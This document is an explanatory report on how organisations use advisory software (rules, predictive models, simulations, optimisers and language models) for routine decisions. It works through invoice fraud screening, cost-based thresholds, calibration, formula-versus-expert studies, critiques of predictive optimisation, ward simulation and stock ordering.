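# Reliability and accountability of AI systems that advise organisations on routine decisions

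## What advisory systems are and how organisations use them

An advisory system is software that turns an organisation's data into a prediction or a recommended action for a recurring decision. Companies use these systems to choose which invoices to check and how much stock to order, hospitals use them to identify patients who may get worse, and tax offices use them to decide whom to inspect. In some organisations an employee approves each recommendation, while in others the software carries it out without human review. Each decision is usually small, but an organisation may make thousands a month, so an error in the software repeats until somebody notices it.

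A company that receives 1,000 supplier invoices a month might use software to catch the fraudulent ones. Its accounting database records each invoice's supplier, amount, purchase order and destination bank account, and the employee who approved it. Before payment, the software computes a few facts from this record and older ones, such as whether the supplier changed its bank details last week or whether the amount is just under the limit above which a manager must sign. It combines these facts into a score. In a well-made system, a score of 0.34 means a 34% chance of fraud. If the score is below a threshold that someone chose in advance, the payment goes through. Otherwise, the software recommends holding it, and an employee calls the supplier on a number from an old file, then releases or refuses the payment. The employee records what the check found, and that record is added to the data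 used to build the next version of the system.

That last record is less reliable than it looks, because it depends partly on which invoices the organisation chose to check. Nobody checks the invoices below the threshold, so a fraud among them usually enters the database as an ordinary paid bill. *Who's bogus?* (2018), a study of value added tax returns in Delhi, faced the same problem with shell companies. Firms that nobody had caught might be bogus or legitimate, and the researchers had to train their model on them anyway.

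Many organisations run some version of this process. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, surveyed its members in October 2025, and its *2026 Anti-Fraud Technology Benchmarking Report* (2026) estimates that 43% of organisations use data analytics to monitor outgoing payments. This is a rough guide at best, because fewer than 1% of the 77,392 members who received the survey sent a usable reply, and ACFE produced the report with SAS, which sells analytics software.

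### Four sources of advice

The software in the example could arrive at its recommendation in different ways. The simplest is to apply a list of rules that people write by hand, such as flagging any invoice from a supplier who shares a bank account with an employee. The system checks the fields of each record and returns every record that matches a rule. Financial auditors, for example, must run journal entry tests when they examine a company's annual accounts. These tests search the company's books for patterns that experience has linked to error or fraud. *Anomaly Detection in General Ledger Data* (Gronewald, Rombach and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tests look only for known patterns and often produce very long lists full of false alarms. Even so, roughly half of the organisations in the ACFE survey use automated red flags or business rules against fraud.

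A predictive model is a rule that software learns from past cases. Its builders supply old records, normally with their outcomes, and a learning procedure finds the combination of facts that best separates one outcome from the other. The model then gives each new case a score or a probability. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) found that 71% of US hospitals had predictive models in their electronic health records in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. Hospitals most often use the models to estimate risks for inpatients, but the fastest growth was in office work. Among hospitals with any such model, the share using one to simplify billing rose from 36% to 61%. Learned models are rarer in fraud work, though ACFE found that the share of organisations using them rose from 18% in 2024 to 25%.

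Simulation with optimisation needs a goal, some limits and a description of how a process works, such as travel times, delivery delays or the cost of running out of stock. The simulation estimates the result of each candidate action, and the optimiser searches for the best one to produce a plan. ORION, a route planner that the parcel carrier UPS introduced in the 2010s, compares many possible sequences of stops and proposes an economical one to the driver. Some organisations go further and keep a "digital twin", a virtual replica of a system or process, fed with live or simulated data. Fraud teams make little use of these so far, and 59% of the organisations in ACFE's survey never expect to adopt one.

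Language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to produce new text, can read the invoice itself, the contract and the related e-mails, then produce a recommendation such as "hold this payment, because the bank details differ from those in the contract". Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, writes that an older tool's prediction is one input to somebody's decision, whereas a language model's recommendation is a proposed action with a rationale. For an auditor, the rationale is much of the appeal. *AuditCopilot* (2025), a research paper on finding bookkeeping fraud with language models, notes that earlier machine-learning models produce risk scores, often without a written justification. It also lists inconsistency, bias and invented facts among the concerns about language models. In ACFE's survey, 16% of organisations already use generative AI, which includes language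 models, in their anti-fraud programmes, most often to detect phishing and scams. Generative AI is more common in hospitals, 31.5% of which had it in their health records in 2024, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*, although some of that use is drafting text rather than advising on decisions.

Organisations also mix these sources. Gronewald and colleagues, for example, tested ways of combining journal entry tests with learned models to reduce false alarms.

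No survey counts advisory systems specifically. The closest official figures for the United States are in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17% to 20% of businesses had used AI in some business function in the previous two weeks. The share was 37% among firms with at least 250 employees and 33.9% in finance and insurance. These figures include uses other than advice, such as writing advertisements with a chatbot, and probably leave out many firms that use stock-ordering software but don't think of it as AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 66% of firms using AI use it only to augment tasks, so in most of them a person still does the work alongside the software.

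### MYCIN, XCON and the cost of rules

The first advisory systems to attract wide attention were the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s. Their builders interviewed specialists and recorded the specialists' knowledge as hundreds of if-then rules.

MYCIN, a program developed at Stanford in the early 1970s, recommended antibiotics for severe infections. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) tested it on ten difficult cases of meningitis. They gave written summaries of the same cases to five infectious disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student. Eight outside specialists, who did not know that one of the prescribers was a program, then rated all the prescriptions and the treatment each patient had actually received. They judged 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, against an average of 55.5% for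 the five faculty specialists. MYCIN covered every treatable infection, while two of the faculty specialists each failed to cover one.

This test was careful but small. MYCIN received 52 acceptable ratings out of 80, and the best specialist received 50. Yu and colleagues left open whether doctors would accept the program and whether patients would do better with it. MYCIN never went into routine clinical use.

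XCON did go into routine use, and the factories of Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a computer manufacturer, used it regularly from January 1980. DEC's customers assembled their machines from a long list of parts, and some orders included parts that would not work together or left out parts the machine needed. XCON, which began as a research program named R1, took in an order and produced a corrected one. According to *R1* (McDermott, 1981), it also produced diagrams of how the 90 or so components of a typical system fitted together. By 1986 it had processed some 80,000 orders with 95% to 98% accuracy, and was saving an estimated $25 million a year.

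XCON's main expense was keeping it correct. It arrived at DEC with about 750 rules. Polit's *R1 And Beyond*, an insider's account from DEC, says that the company's engineers needed about a year and much help from the university before they could maintain the program themselves. By then it had 1,000 rules, and it later reached 2,500. Polit thought that maintenance was probably the largest cost of any expert system. DEC ended up training its maintainers with a fourteen-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that by 1987 XCON had 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year, or some 60 a week. The program was also becoming harder to change, so DEC designed a new language in which to rewrite the rules.

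A learned model replaces much of this writing with examples. Mellon Bank made the switch in the early 1990s, and American Banker's *Neural network proves potent ally in war against credit card fraud* gives the figures. The bank's old system flagged any credit card account with more than four transactions in a day. It produced up to 1,000 flags a day, and investigators found one fraud a week among them. The new system used a neural network, a kind of model that adjusts many internal weights until its scores fit the examples. Flags fell to about 400 a day, and investigators found four frauds a day. They had been checking as many as 7,000 flags for each fraud they found, and now checked about 100. These are the bank's own numbers after seven months, with no comparison group, and the old rule was so crude that almost any replacement might have beaten it. Still, a difference of that size explains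 why card issuers bought the new systems quickly.

A learned model still needs maintenance. Somebody has to supply fresh examples and check that it still works, which takes less work than rewriting 60 rules a week but is easier to forget.

### Measuring a model on 1,000 invoices

Suppose that 50 of the company's 1,000 invoices are fraudulent. The model flags 100 invoices, and 30 of those turn out to be frauds.

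| | Fraudulent | Legitimate | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 880 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model flags, here 30 of 50, or 60%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, here 30 of 100, or 30%. A finance director who worries about losses will care most about sensitivity, because the model missed 20 frauds. Positive predictive value affects the clerk who phones suppliers, because seven in ten calls go to honest ones.

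The share of invoices that the model classifies correctly is a poor substitute for either. Here it is 91%, lower than the 95% that a system would score if it never flagged anything.

Positive predictive value also depends on how common fraud is. If the same model is used at a company where only 10 invoices in 1,000 are fraudulent, and it still catches 60% of frauds and wrongly flags the same proportion of honest invoices as before, it will flag about 79 invoices in every 1,000. Only 6 of those will be fraudulent, so the positive predictive value drops to about 8%.

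Both measures also change with the threshold. Lowering it catches more frauds but leads to more wasted calls. Analysts use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to judge a model independently of any one threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen other case. The company's 50 frauds and 950 legitimate invoices can be paired in 47,500 ways, and an AUROC of 0.9 means that the fraud has the higher score in 42,750 of those pairs. A model that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

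AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it cannot show whether the probabilities are right. A model's probabilities are calibrated if, for example, about 20 in 100 of the invoices it gives a 20% chance of fraud prove fraudulent. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate the difference with ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In a test on 894 women, its AUROC was 0.91. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC at 0.91, but no patient could then reach the 10% threshold that specialists often recommend for advanced surgery. Calibration matters just as much to a company that multiplies the chance of fraud by the invoice amount to decide which invoices to call about.

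AUROC has another practical limit because it measures the quality of the whole ranking, while an auditor may have time to review only the top 100 entries. *Machine learning for journal entry testing* (2026) finds that studies of accounting data typically score whole rankings and do not examine which kinds of anomaly a review list of fixed length would contain.

All these figures describe how a model performs on its test data. They can become wrong when the data the model meets in use differs from the data it was built on, which is called distribution shift. This can happen because the suppliers change, fraud becomes more or less common, or fraudsters find a new method.

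### Accuracy, benefit and responsibility

An accurate prediction may not help the organisation that acts on it. *Is Model Accuracy Enough?* (Barwahwala, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) reports a field test with the tax department of an Indian state, which was looking for bogus firms. The International Centre for Tax and Development (ICTD) describes these as firms that issue fake receipts to genuine firms so that the genuine firms can pay less tax. The researchers trained a model on several years of tax returns, and inspectors visited the firms it marked as suspicious. The model was good at finding firms that did not exist, both on old data and in the field. However, a comparison with a random group of firms withheld from inspection showed that the visits brought no significant increase in cancelled registrations or recovered tax. The paper attributes this to selection bias and the difficulty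 of fitting the model into the department's existing administrative systems.

Without the group that the inspectors left alone, the department could easily have considered the project a success. The invoice checker can fail in the same way, because a correct flag may save nothing if it arrives after the money has left the account.

A third question is who answers for wrong advice, which testing the model cannot settle. The company in the example paid 20 fraudulent invoices. The clerk never saw them, the finance department set the threshold, and an outside vendor may have built the model. Accountability, the obligation to explain and justify one's conduct to a body that can impose consequences, could fall on any of them. Hospitals already divide the work in this way. Chang and colleagues found that 80% of hospitals using predictive models had models from the developer of their health record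 software, and 74% reported that more than one body in the hospital or its parent system was accountable for evaluating them. A quarter named four such bodies. Those duties cover checking the models but do not establish who must explain a missed diagnosis to the patient.

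## From a prediction to a recommended action

A company that knows an invoice has a 34% chance of being fraudulent still has to decide what to do with it. Most advisory systems choose which action to recommend by comparing the probability with a threshold, and the best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### Setting the threshold by cost

Let p be the probability that an invoice is fraudulent. Holding an honest invoice is a false alarm and costs a. Paying a fraudulent one is a missed case and costs b. Assume that correct decisions cost nothing. If the company holds the invoice, its expected cost is (1 − p)a, because it loses a only when the invoice is honest. If it pays, its expected cost is pb. Holding is cheaper when pb > (1 − p)a, which rearranges to

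p > a/(a + b).

If a needless review costs $50 and a missed fraud costs $950, the threshold for holding an invoice is a 50/1,000, or 5%, chance of fraud. The invoice with a 34% chance of fraud costs $33 on average to hold and $323 to pay, so the company should hold it. An invoice with a 3% chance costs $48.50 on average to hold and $28.50 to pay, so the company should pay it.

At a 5% threshold, 19 out of 20 calls about borderline invoices will go to honest suppliers. This is correct at these costs, though the clerk may find it absurd. Complaints about wasted calls justify raising the threshold only if the calls cost more than $50.

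The threshold depends only on the differences in cost between right and wrong decisions, so it is safe to assume that correct decisions cost nothing, even though a call about a real fraud takes time too. If every review costs $50 and every missed fraud costs $1,000, catching a fraud saves $950 and the threshold is still 5%. Using a single value for b, the cost of a missed fraud, is a more serious simplification. If b is the amount of the invoice, the threshold should be 20% for a $200 invoice and 0.5% for one of $9,950.

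In practice, organisations often set thresholds in other ways. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, note that an organisation's budget can determine the threshold. If 100 invoices exceed 5% and the clerk has time for only 60 calls, the company will pay 40 invoices that it ought to hold. Some thresholds have no known basis. Many US courts consult the Public Safety Assessment, which scores the risk of releasing a defendant before trial, and a widely circulated chart converts its scores into recommendations. Liu and colleagues could not establish how the chart's cut-offs were chosen.

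The threshold rule also needs calibrated probabilities. Suppose a model halves every probability, so that invoices with an 8% chance of fraud get a score of 4% and the system pays them. Among 1,000 such invoices, 80 frauds go through and cost $76,000, while holding all 1,000 would have cost $46,000 in needless reviews. Halving the scores doesn't change their order, so the model's AUROC stays the same. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes the opposite error in the Public Safety Assessment. Its developers used 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions, but violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common in some of the places that use it. The thresholds there are far too low for the real risk, so courts detain too many people.

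### Formulas against experts

All this assumes that the model's probability deserves more trust than the clerk's hunch. Researchers have been comparing the two for about a century.

In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the Illinois parole board to predict which prisoners would reoffend after release. He picked 21 facts, such as age, type of offence and whether the man had ever held a job, gave a point for each favourable one and added up the points. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that only one of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

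Burgess also compared the tally with the opinions of prison psychiatrists. In Recht's figures, 86% of the men whom the tally marked as safe stayed out of trouble, compared with 85% and 80% for two psychiatrists. Among the men marked as likely to reoffend, the tally was right 51% of the time and the psychiatrists 30% and 51%. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) gives a slightly different account, in which three psychiatrists did a little better than the tally at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure. In both accounts the psychiatrists, unlike the tally, could leave a man unclassified.

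The psychologist Paul Meehl generalised this in the 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, asking whether an expert or a formula would better predict which of a few possible outcomes would occur, given the same facts about a person. Meehl was comparing only how well each combined the facts. An expert might still have to interview the patient and record observations, and Meehl thought expertise indispensable for open-ended questions.

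About 20 studies had compared formulas with experts by then, and Grove and Meehl report that the formula equalled or beat the experts in every one. In a 1943 study, college counsellors predicted new students' grades. They had interviewed each student and had the results of personality and interest tests, as well as an eight-page form about matters such as hobbies and siblings. An equation that used only the student's school grades and an aptitude score did about as well as the counsellors for women and better for men.

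Grove, Zald and colleagues later pooled 136 studies in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. The studies covered medical diagnosis, success in training, parole violations and the bankruptcy of firms. By Grove and Meehl's count, 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 found the two roughly equal and 8 favoured the experts. They counted a study as favouring one side only if the gap was at least about as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. The eight exceptions had nothing obvious in common, and experience made little difference to the experts' accuracy. Recht reports that in a 2006 meta-analysis by Ægisdóttir and colleagues, 52% of 48 comparisons favoured statistical methods, 38% were close and 10% favoured the experts.

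A formula usually does at least as well as human judgment, and nearly half of Grove's studies were ties. Grove and Meehl would choose the formula when the two tie because it costs less to run. For a hospital or a bank, the consequences of errors also matter. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) concludes that rules and doctors probably differ because they use different thresholds for calling a patient ill, and that the better method depends on the harm of a false alarm and the benefit of a correct diagnosis.

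### Why averages favour the formula

Recht argues that the result holds almost by definition when there are few possible outcomes, a machine can read the data, and everyone agrees to judge predictions by their average success.

Suppose that 200 invoices have identical entries for every fact in the database, and 12 of them are fraudulent. Those facts give no reason to treat any of the 200 differently from the others. Holding them all costs $50 for each of the 188 legitimate invoices, or $9,400. Paying them all costs $950 for each of the 12 fraudulent ones, or $11,400. The company should therefore hold them all, and no clerk, however experienced, could do better from the same facts except by luck.

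The general argument divides all cases into such groups. If q is the share of a group's cases with the outcome in question, the average cost per case is (1 − q)a for acting and qb for not acting, which gives the threshold rule again with q in place of p. Probability forecasts are often penalised by the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast p and the outcome, which is 1 or 0. The average penalty for a group is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p = q. Under either scoring method, the best answer for a group depends only on how often the outcome occurs in it. Recht calls this "metrical determinism" because the choice of measure determines the best procedure.

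This derivation proves less than it seems to. The best rule uses rates that nobody knows in advance, and a real model has to estimate them from old cases, which may be few, incomplete or out of date. Recht acknowledges this and warns that statistical prediction is easy to do badly. The derivation also assumes that the expert and the formula have the same facts. In most of Grove's studies, the experts had extra information and still usually failed to beat the formula, a finding about people that algebra alone could not have predicted.

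Meehl accepted that an expert can beat a statistical table by knowing something the table leaves out. In his example, a table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday the professor has a broken leg. A person who knows this will put the chance near zero, while the table still gives 90%. Similarly, a clerk may know that a supplier really has moved to a new bank. Meehl proposed tracking the results of these exceptions too, so that "always the actuary will have the final word". Suppose the clerk releases 40 flagged invoices without the usual call because each seems special, and the company later checks all 40. If one was fraudulent, the rate is 2.5%, below the 5% threshold, and the company should let the clerk keep making exceptions. If four were fraudulent, the rate is 10%, and the company should insist on the calls.

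Recht warns that practitioners who defer to software all day can lose their expertise, tire of feeding data into overloaded computer systems, and become complacent because following a formula is drudgery. He adds that doctors and judges also weigh benefits that scores leave out, and that people affected by a decision care more about their own case than about the average. Recht takes the first three problems from a book by the psychologist Gary Klein and doesn't quantify them, so they are hard to weigh against a measured gain in accuracy. They still give an organisation reason to think about which decisions it hands over to software.

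### Predicting an outcome and changing it

An accurate prediction can also point to a useless action. Suppose a phone company earns $500 from each customer who stays and can offer a discount that costs it $40.

| Customer | Chance of leaving without the discount | Chance of leaving with it | Expected gain from the offer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moving abroad | 80% | 80% | −$40 |
| Unhappy with the price | 30% | 10% | $60 |
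| Content | 5% | 5% | −$40 |

A model that accurately predicts which customers will leave will put a customer who is moving abroad at the top of the list. The company will then spend money on someone no discount would keep. Wang and colleagues give a similar example of a student who is likely to drop out because they are moving to another city, and who would gain little from extra help.

Statisticians write Y(0) for what would happen to a person without the action and Y(1) for what would happen with it. Risk is the expected value of Y(0), given what the organisation knows about the person. The effect of acting is the expected value of Y(1) − Y(0). The effect is much harder to estimate than the risk. For example, a company that offers discounts to keep customers from leaving never sees both outcomes for the same customer. It can offer the discount to a random half of its customers and compare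 how many leave with and without it among those with similar records. Without that experiment, it has to assume that its records contain everything that influenced both who got a discount and who left.

The invoice threshold is based on the assumption that a review always stops a fraud. If reviews stop only a share e of the frauds they examine, the threshold becomes a/(a + eb). If e is one half, the threshold rises from 5% to about 9.5%. If e is zero, no probability is high enough to justify a call. The inspections of bogus firms in India, which recovered no significant extra tax, came close to the case where e is zero.

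A US programme scored people on unemployment benefit from 1 to 20 by how long they were likely to need it, and required those with high scores to attend employment and training services. When a local office had places for only some of the people with a given score, it chose among them at random. Black and colleagues (2003) used these random choices to measure the effect of the services. Liu and colleagues report that claimants in the programme went back to work earlier, but that those at moderate risk benefited most. Better predictions of who would stay unemployed longest would not have directed the services to the people they helped most.

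From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department gave schools a score for each pupil in grades 6 to 9, based on more than 40 facts, that estimated the pupil's chance of graduating on time. It did not prescribe what schools should do with the scores and kept no systematic record of what they did. An observational study suggested that the scores had little or no effect on students. By contrast, a programme at Georgia State University that tied data to an advising protocol raised graduation rates by seven percentage points in a six-year randomised trial.

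Pricing has the same difficulty. A hotel that charges more on busy weekends will have records in which high prices go with full rooms. A model trained on these records may predict bookings well and still recommend a price so high that the rooms stay empty. *The Power and Limits of Predictive Approaches to Observational-Data-Driven Optimization* (Bertsimas, 2016) tested prediction-based methods on data about setting interest rates and found that they can work well in practice but have some critical limits. A seller needs only a price that earns close to the best possible profit, and an incorrect model of demand sometimes leads to one.

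Prediction alone is enough when the organisation already knows what effect its action will have. The standard example, from Kleinberg and colleagues (2015), is deciding whether to carry an umbrella, which keeps its owner dry but doesn't affect the rain. Liu and colleagues suggest that a Los Angeles project, which predicts who will become homeless and offers them a sizeable cash benefit, may be close to this case. If the money works for nearly everyone, the project only needs to predict risk. An organisation may also have moral reasons to serve the people at highest risk, even if others would gain more. Liu and colleagues accept this but want the organisation to state those reasons openly instead of presenting the choice as efficient.

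### The case against predicting people's futures

Wang and colleagues criticise this gap between prediction and action more broadly. They focus on what they call predictive optimization, the use of machine learning to predict a person's future and then decide something about that person. The term covers many lending and hiring systems, but not stock orders or delivery routes. They searched 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples and examined eight closely, including a loan model, a hiring platform and COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use.

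They raise seven objections, starting with the difference between predicting and intervening. The second is that a model often predicts a stand-in for what its owner cares about. ImpactPro, a system for choosing patients for extra care, predicted healthcare costs instead of needs, though patients with poor access to care can be very ill and cost little. The third is distribution shift, as in the courts with little violent crime. The fourth is that many social outcomes are hard to predict by any method. COMPAS could use 137 facts about each defendant, but a formula using two facts did nearly as well, as did people with little or no legal expertise.

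The fifth objection is that a calibrated model cannot in general have the same rate of false alarms for groups with different rates of the outcome, and better engineering cannot change this. The sixth is that people need a way to challenge errors, and a proper appeals process uses up much of the money that automation was supposed to save. The last is that people change their behaviour to suit the model. A proposed score for allocating kidneys, based on predicted years of life after a transplant, would have given patients a reason to neglect their kidneys, because those whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have had a better chance of a transplant.

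Wang and colleagues conclude from these objections that such systems are illegitimate by default, and that developers should have to justify each one before anyone uses it. They offer 27 questions to guide that justification. In the abstract of the version published in 2024, they state the thesis differently, writing that the flaws cause predictive optimization to "fail on its own terms". Those terms are the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that its sellers promise.

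The evidence is uneven. For Velogica, a life insurance model, all seven objections rest on partial or circumstantial evidence. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to developers' secrecy, which is a fair reason to demand disclosure but doesn't show that the model fails. They chose the eight systems for their serious consequences and wide use, so the sample can't show how often ordinary systems go wrong. They see little harm in a travel agency predicting who may want a holiday and sending those people advertisements. They set a higher standard for governments, and for decisions that have severe consequences or that people cannot avoid by going elsewhere.

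### Compared with what?

Wang and colleagues themselves set out the reply that somebody has to make these decisions anyway, and the alternative is often a person who predicts worse. Human judgement is noisy, costly and biased, and a judge or manager need not state what they are aiming for. Burgess wanted the parole tally to make release decisions more liberal and less political. The meta-analyses support the reply as far as accuracy goes. COMPAS only matched amateurs in accuracy, but that result doesn't show that the amateurs predicted better.

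But the reply works better for simple formulas than for commercial products. If two facts predict nearly as well as COMPAS, a court can get most of the accuracy from a rule that a defendant can read and dispute. The reply also doesn't answer the objection about interventions, since a better prediction of who will miss a court date is little use if a reminder would have brought them in. Wang and colleagues suggest replacing some models with published categories, as US authorities did when they offered scarce COVID-19 vaccines first to groups such as health workers and older people. They also suggest allocating some scarce places and grants by lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard.

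In a working paper that grew out of a five-day workshop, Liu and 34 co-authors, including Recht and all four critics of predictive optimization, ask organisations to compare a model with the "bureaucratic counterfactual", the rules and habits that would decide without it. Even a large change after a model is introduced may not settle this comparison. Pretrial detention in New Jersey fell by 67% after the state brought in algorithmic risk scores, but the state also made wider reforms at the same time, including a commitment to end money bail.

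The paper makes four proposals. The first is that an organisation should ask whether it needs a prediction at all, and write down how the score is supposed to change a decision and how that decision is supposed to change an outcome. When help is very scarce, paying for more of it usually achieves more than targeting it better. The second is that, if a model still seems worthwhile, its builders should consider estimating the effect of the action instead of the risk, and collecting the data they need instead of relying on existing billing data. The third is to measure results in use, with experiments where possible and with the views of the people affected. The fourth is permanent oversight, so that people who receive wrong decisions can get an explanation without going to court. Disabled people in Idaho had to bring a class action after the state's automated assessments cut their benefits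 by 20% to 30% without explanation.

Estimating effects does not guarantee better decisions. Liu and colleagues mention an earlier trial in which randomly chosen caseworkers received a tool that recommended the employment programme with the largest estimated benefit for each jobseeker, but largely ignored it.

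## Advice from simulation and optimisation

A predictive model learns from what an organisation has already done, so it is a poor guide to a plan that nobody has tried. A simulation lets the organisation try the plan in software first, and an optimiser can search many plans for the best one.

### Trying out plans on a simulated ward

Suppose a hospital ward has 22 beds and admits an average of five patients a day, who stay for an average of four days. When the ward is full, new patients wait in the emergency department. The managers could add two beds, or arrange medicines and transport earlier so that the average stay falls to 3.6 days.

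The simulation describes the ward at each moment with a few numbers, known as state variables, which are the number of occupied beds, the time at which each patient will leave and the number of people waiting. Rules of change update these numbers. For example, when a patient leaves, the first person in the queue takes the bed. The arrival times and lengths of stay are random inputs, which the program draws from distributions that match the hospital's records. One simulated month might be unusually busy, so the program simulates hundreds of months. It discards the first days of each run because the simulated ward starts empty. It then repeats the runs for each plan, preferably with the same arrivals, so that chance differences in arrivals don't make one plan look better.

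This ward is simple enough for queueing theory to give the averages that long simulation runs would approach, assuming that patients arrive independently and their stays are exponentially distributed.

| Plan | Average wait for a bed |
| --- | --- |
| 22 beds, 4-day stay (no change) | 27 hours |
| 24 beds, 4-day stay | 7 hours |
| 22 beds, 3.6-day stay | 6 hours |

The ward is 91% full on average, so a little extra room shortens the queue a lot. Discharging patients earlier shortens it slightly more than adding two beds would, and may well cost less.

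*Lean thinking by integrating with discrete event simulation and design of experiments* describes a model for expanding an emergency department. After simulating a week 30 times, the researchers recommended increasing one unit's beds from 10 to 30, hiring four porters and employing two fewer physicians. In the simulation, their full plan shortened the average patient's stay by about 29 hours.

The US National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) requires a digital twin to stay up to date with data from its physical counterpart and to make predictions that inform decisions about it. The ward's twin might load current bed occupancy every hour and simulate the coming night, so that a manager could decide in the afternoon whether to open extra beds. Azamfirei, Bica and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare Digital Twins Across Scales*, suggest that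 the interval between updates should be short compared with the time over which the decision has its effects.

Many products and studies use the term "digital twin" loosely. *A scoping review of human digital twins in healthcare applications* found that only 18 of 149 studies met the National Academies' criteria. Live data keep a simulation's starting point accurate, but they can't show how staff would behave under a plan that a hospital has never used.

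### Checking a simulation

*Quality assurance*, a guide for UK government analysts, distinguishes verification from validation. Verification checks whether the program is free of errors and meets its specification. For example, it should catch a bug that lets new patients jump the queue in a simulated hospital ward. Validation checks whether the model is fit for its intended use. Code that meets its specification may still fail validation if the specification omits the fact that nobody cleans beds at night. That omission could be harmless in a model for planning next year's budget but cause serious errors in one for managing tonight's admissions.

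Simulation modellers use "calibration" to mean adjusting hard-to-measure parameters until the model's output resembles the records, rather than matching probabilities to frequencies. A modeller who doesn't know how long a bed stands empty between patients might try two, four and six hours, and keep whichever reproduces last year's waiting times. Those waiting times are then no longer independent evidence for the model, so a fair test needs data from a different period, ideally one in which the ward worked differently.

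Even a model that passes such a test can be wrong about a new policy. Suppose two teams model the ward. The first team assumes that patients stay four days because their treatment takes that long. The second assumes that doctors send patients home sooner when beds are scarce, which keeps the ward about 91% full whatever its size. Both models reproduce the past equally well, because the ward has always had 22 beds. For 24 beds, the first model predicts a wait of 7 hours. The second predicts that the average stay will rise to almost 4.4 days and that patients will still wait more than a day, almost as long as before. More records from the 22-bed ward would not show which model is right, but a month with several beds closed might.

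According to *Heterogeneous donor circles for fair liver transplant allocation*, the simulator that US policymakers use to compare rules for allocating donated livers predicts from past behaviour whether a patient will accept an organ. Distance counted for more in those past decisions because organs were not widely shared, which is a weakness when researchers use the simulator to judge policies that would share them more widely. The US transplant simulators also draw their donors and patients from historical records, and *Creating synthetic populations in transplantation* links some of their inaccurate projections to rapid changes in who donates and who needs an organ.

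*UserArena* (2026) measured how far such models can disagree. It compared several programs that simulate shoppers with an online shopping service's live test of a new ranking policy. Every program used the same product catalogue and the same 5,000 users for each policy. The best simulator predicted 71% of the real change in the click rate, while the others built for the task predicted between 2% and 30%.

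### How much stock to order

Some problems are simple enough to optimise on paper. For example, a shop must order a product once, before it knows the demand. It loses 6 in margin for each unit it is short and 2 for each unit left over.

Let F(Q) be the probability that demand is no more than Q units. If the shop has already decided on Q units and considers one more, the extra unit will go unsold with probability F(Q) and cost 2. Otherwise it will sell and save 6. The extra unit is worth ordering as long as 6(1 − F(Q)) > 2F(Q), or

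F(Q) < 6/(6 + 2) = 0.75.

The shop should therefore order the 75th percentile of demand. If demand is normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, this is 100 + 0.674 × 20, or about 113 units. Shortages and leftovers will cost 51 on average, compared with 64 if the shop orders the expected demand of 100.

The quality of the formula's answer depends on how accurate the forecast is. The next table shows what happens if the shop orders 113 and the true mean differs from the forecast.

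| True mean demand | Best order | Average cost of ordering 113 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80 | 93 | 69 |
| 100 | 113 | 51 |
| 120 | 133 | 82 |

The best order would cost 51 in every row. Underestimating demand is more expensive than overestimating it because lost sales cost more than leftovers. If the true mean is 120, the shop runs out 64% of the time. An error in the standard deviation affects the budget more than the order. If the standard deviation is really 40, the best order is 127, at a cost of 102. Ordering 113 costs only slightly more, at 108, but that is more than double the 51 the shop had planned for.

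An underestimate of demand can also go unnoticed. A shop that sells out of 113 units records 113 sales, however many customers it turned away, and if it treats sales as demand, it will order too little again. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese retailer Alibaba, on its Tmall platform, estimates the missing demand from the time of day an item ran out. Because the costs of shortages and leftover stock are also hard to measure, Alibaba judges its ordering by the share of days that end with an item out of stock and by how long stock sits in the warehouse.

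### The optimiser's curse

Suppose a manager compares ten plans, each of which would actually save $100,000 a year. The estimated savings contain independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of $20,000. The manager picks the plan with the highest estimate, which is the one with the most favourable error. On average, that estimate is 1.54 standard deviations too high, or about $131,000.

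*Decision System Engineering* (2026) calculates this optimiser's curse by multiplying the size of the errors by the expected maximum of N standard normal draws, where N is the number of options. The multiplier is 0.56 for two options, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred, so a program that searches thousands of plans is more exposed than a committee comparing three. Auction bidders suffer the same effect. In classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, the winning bid averaged $10.01.

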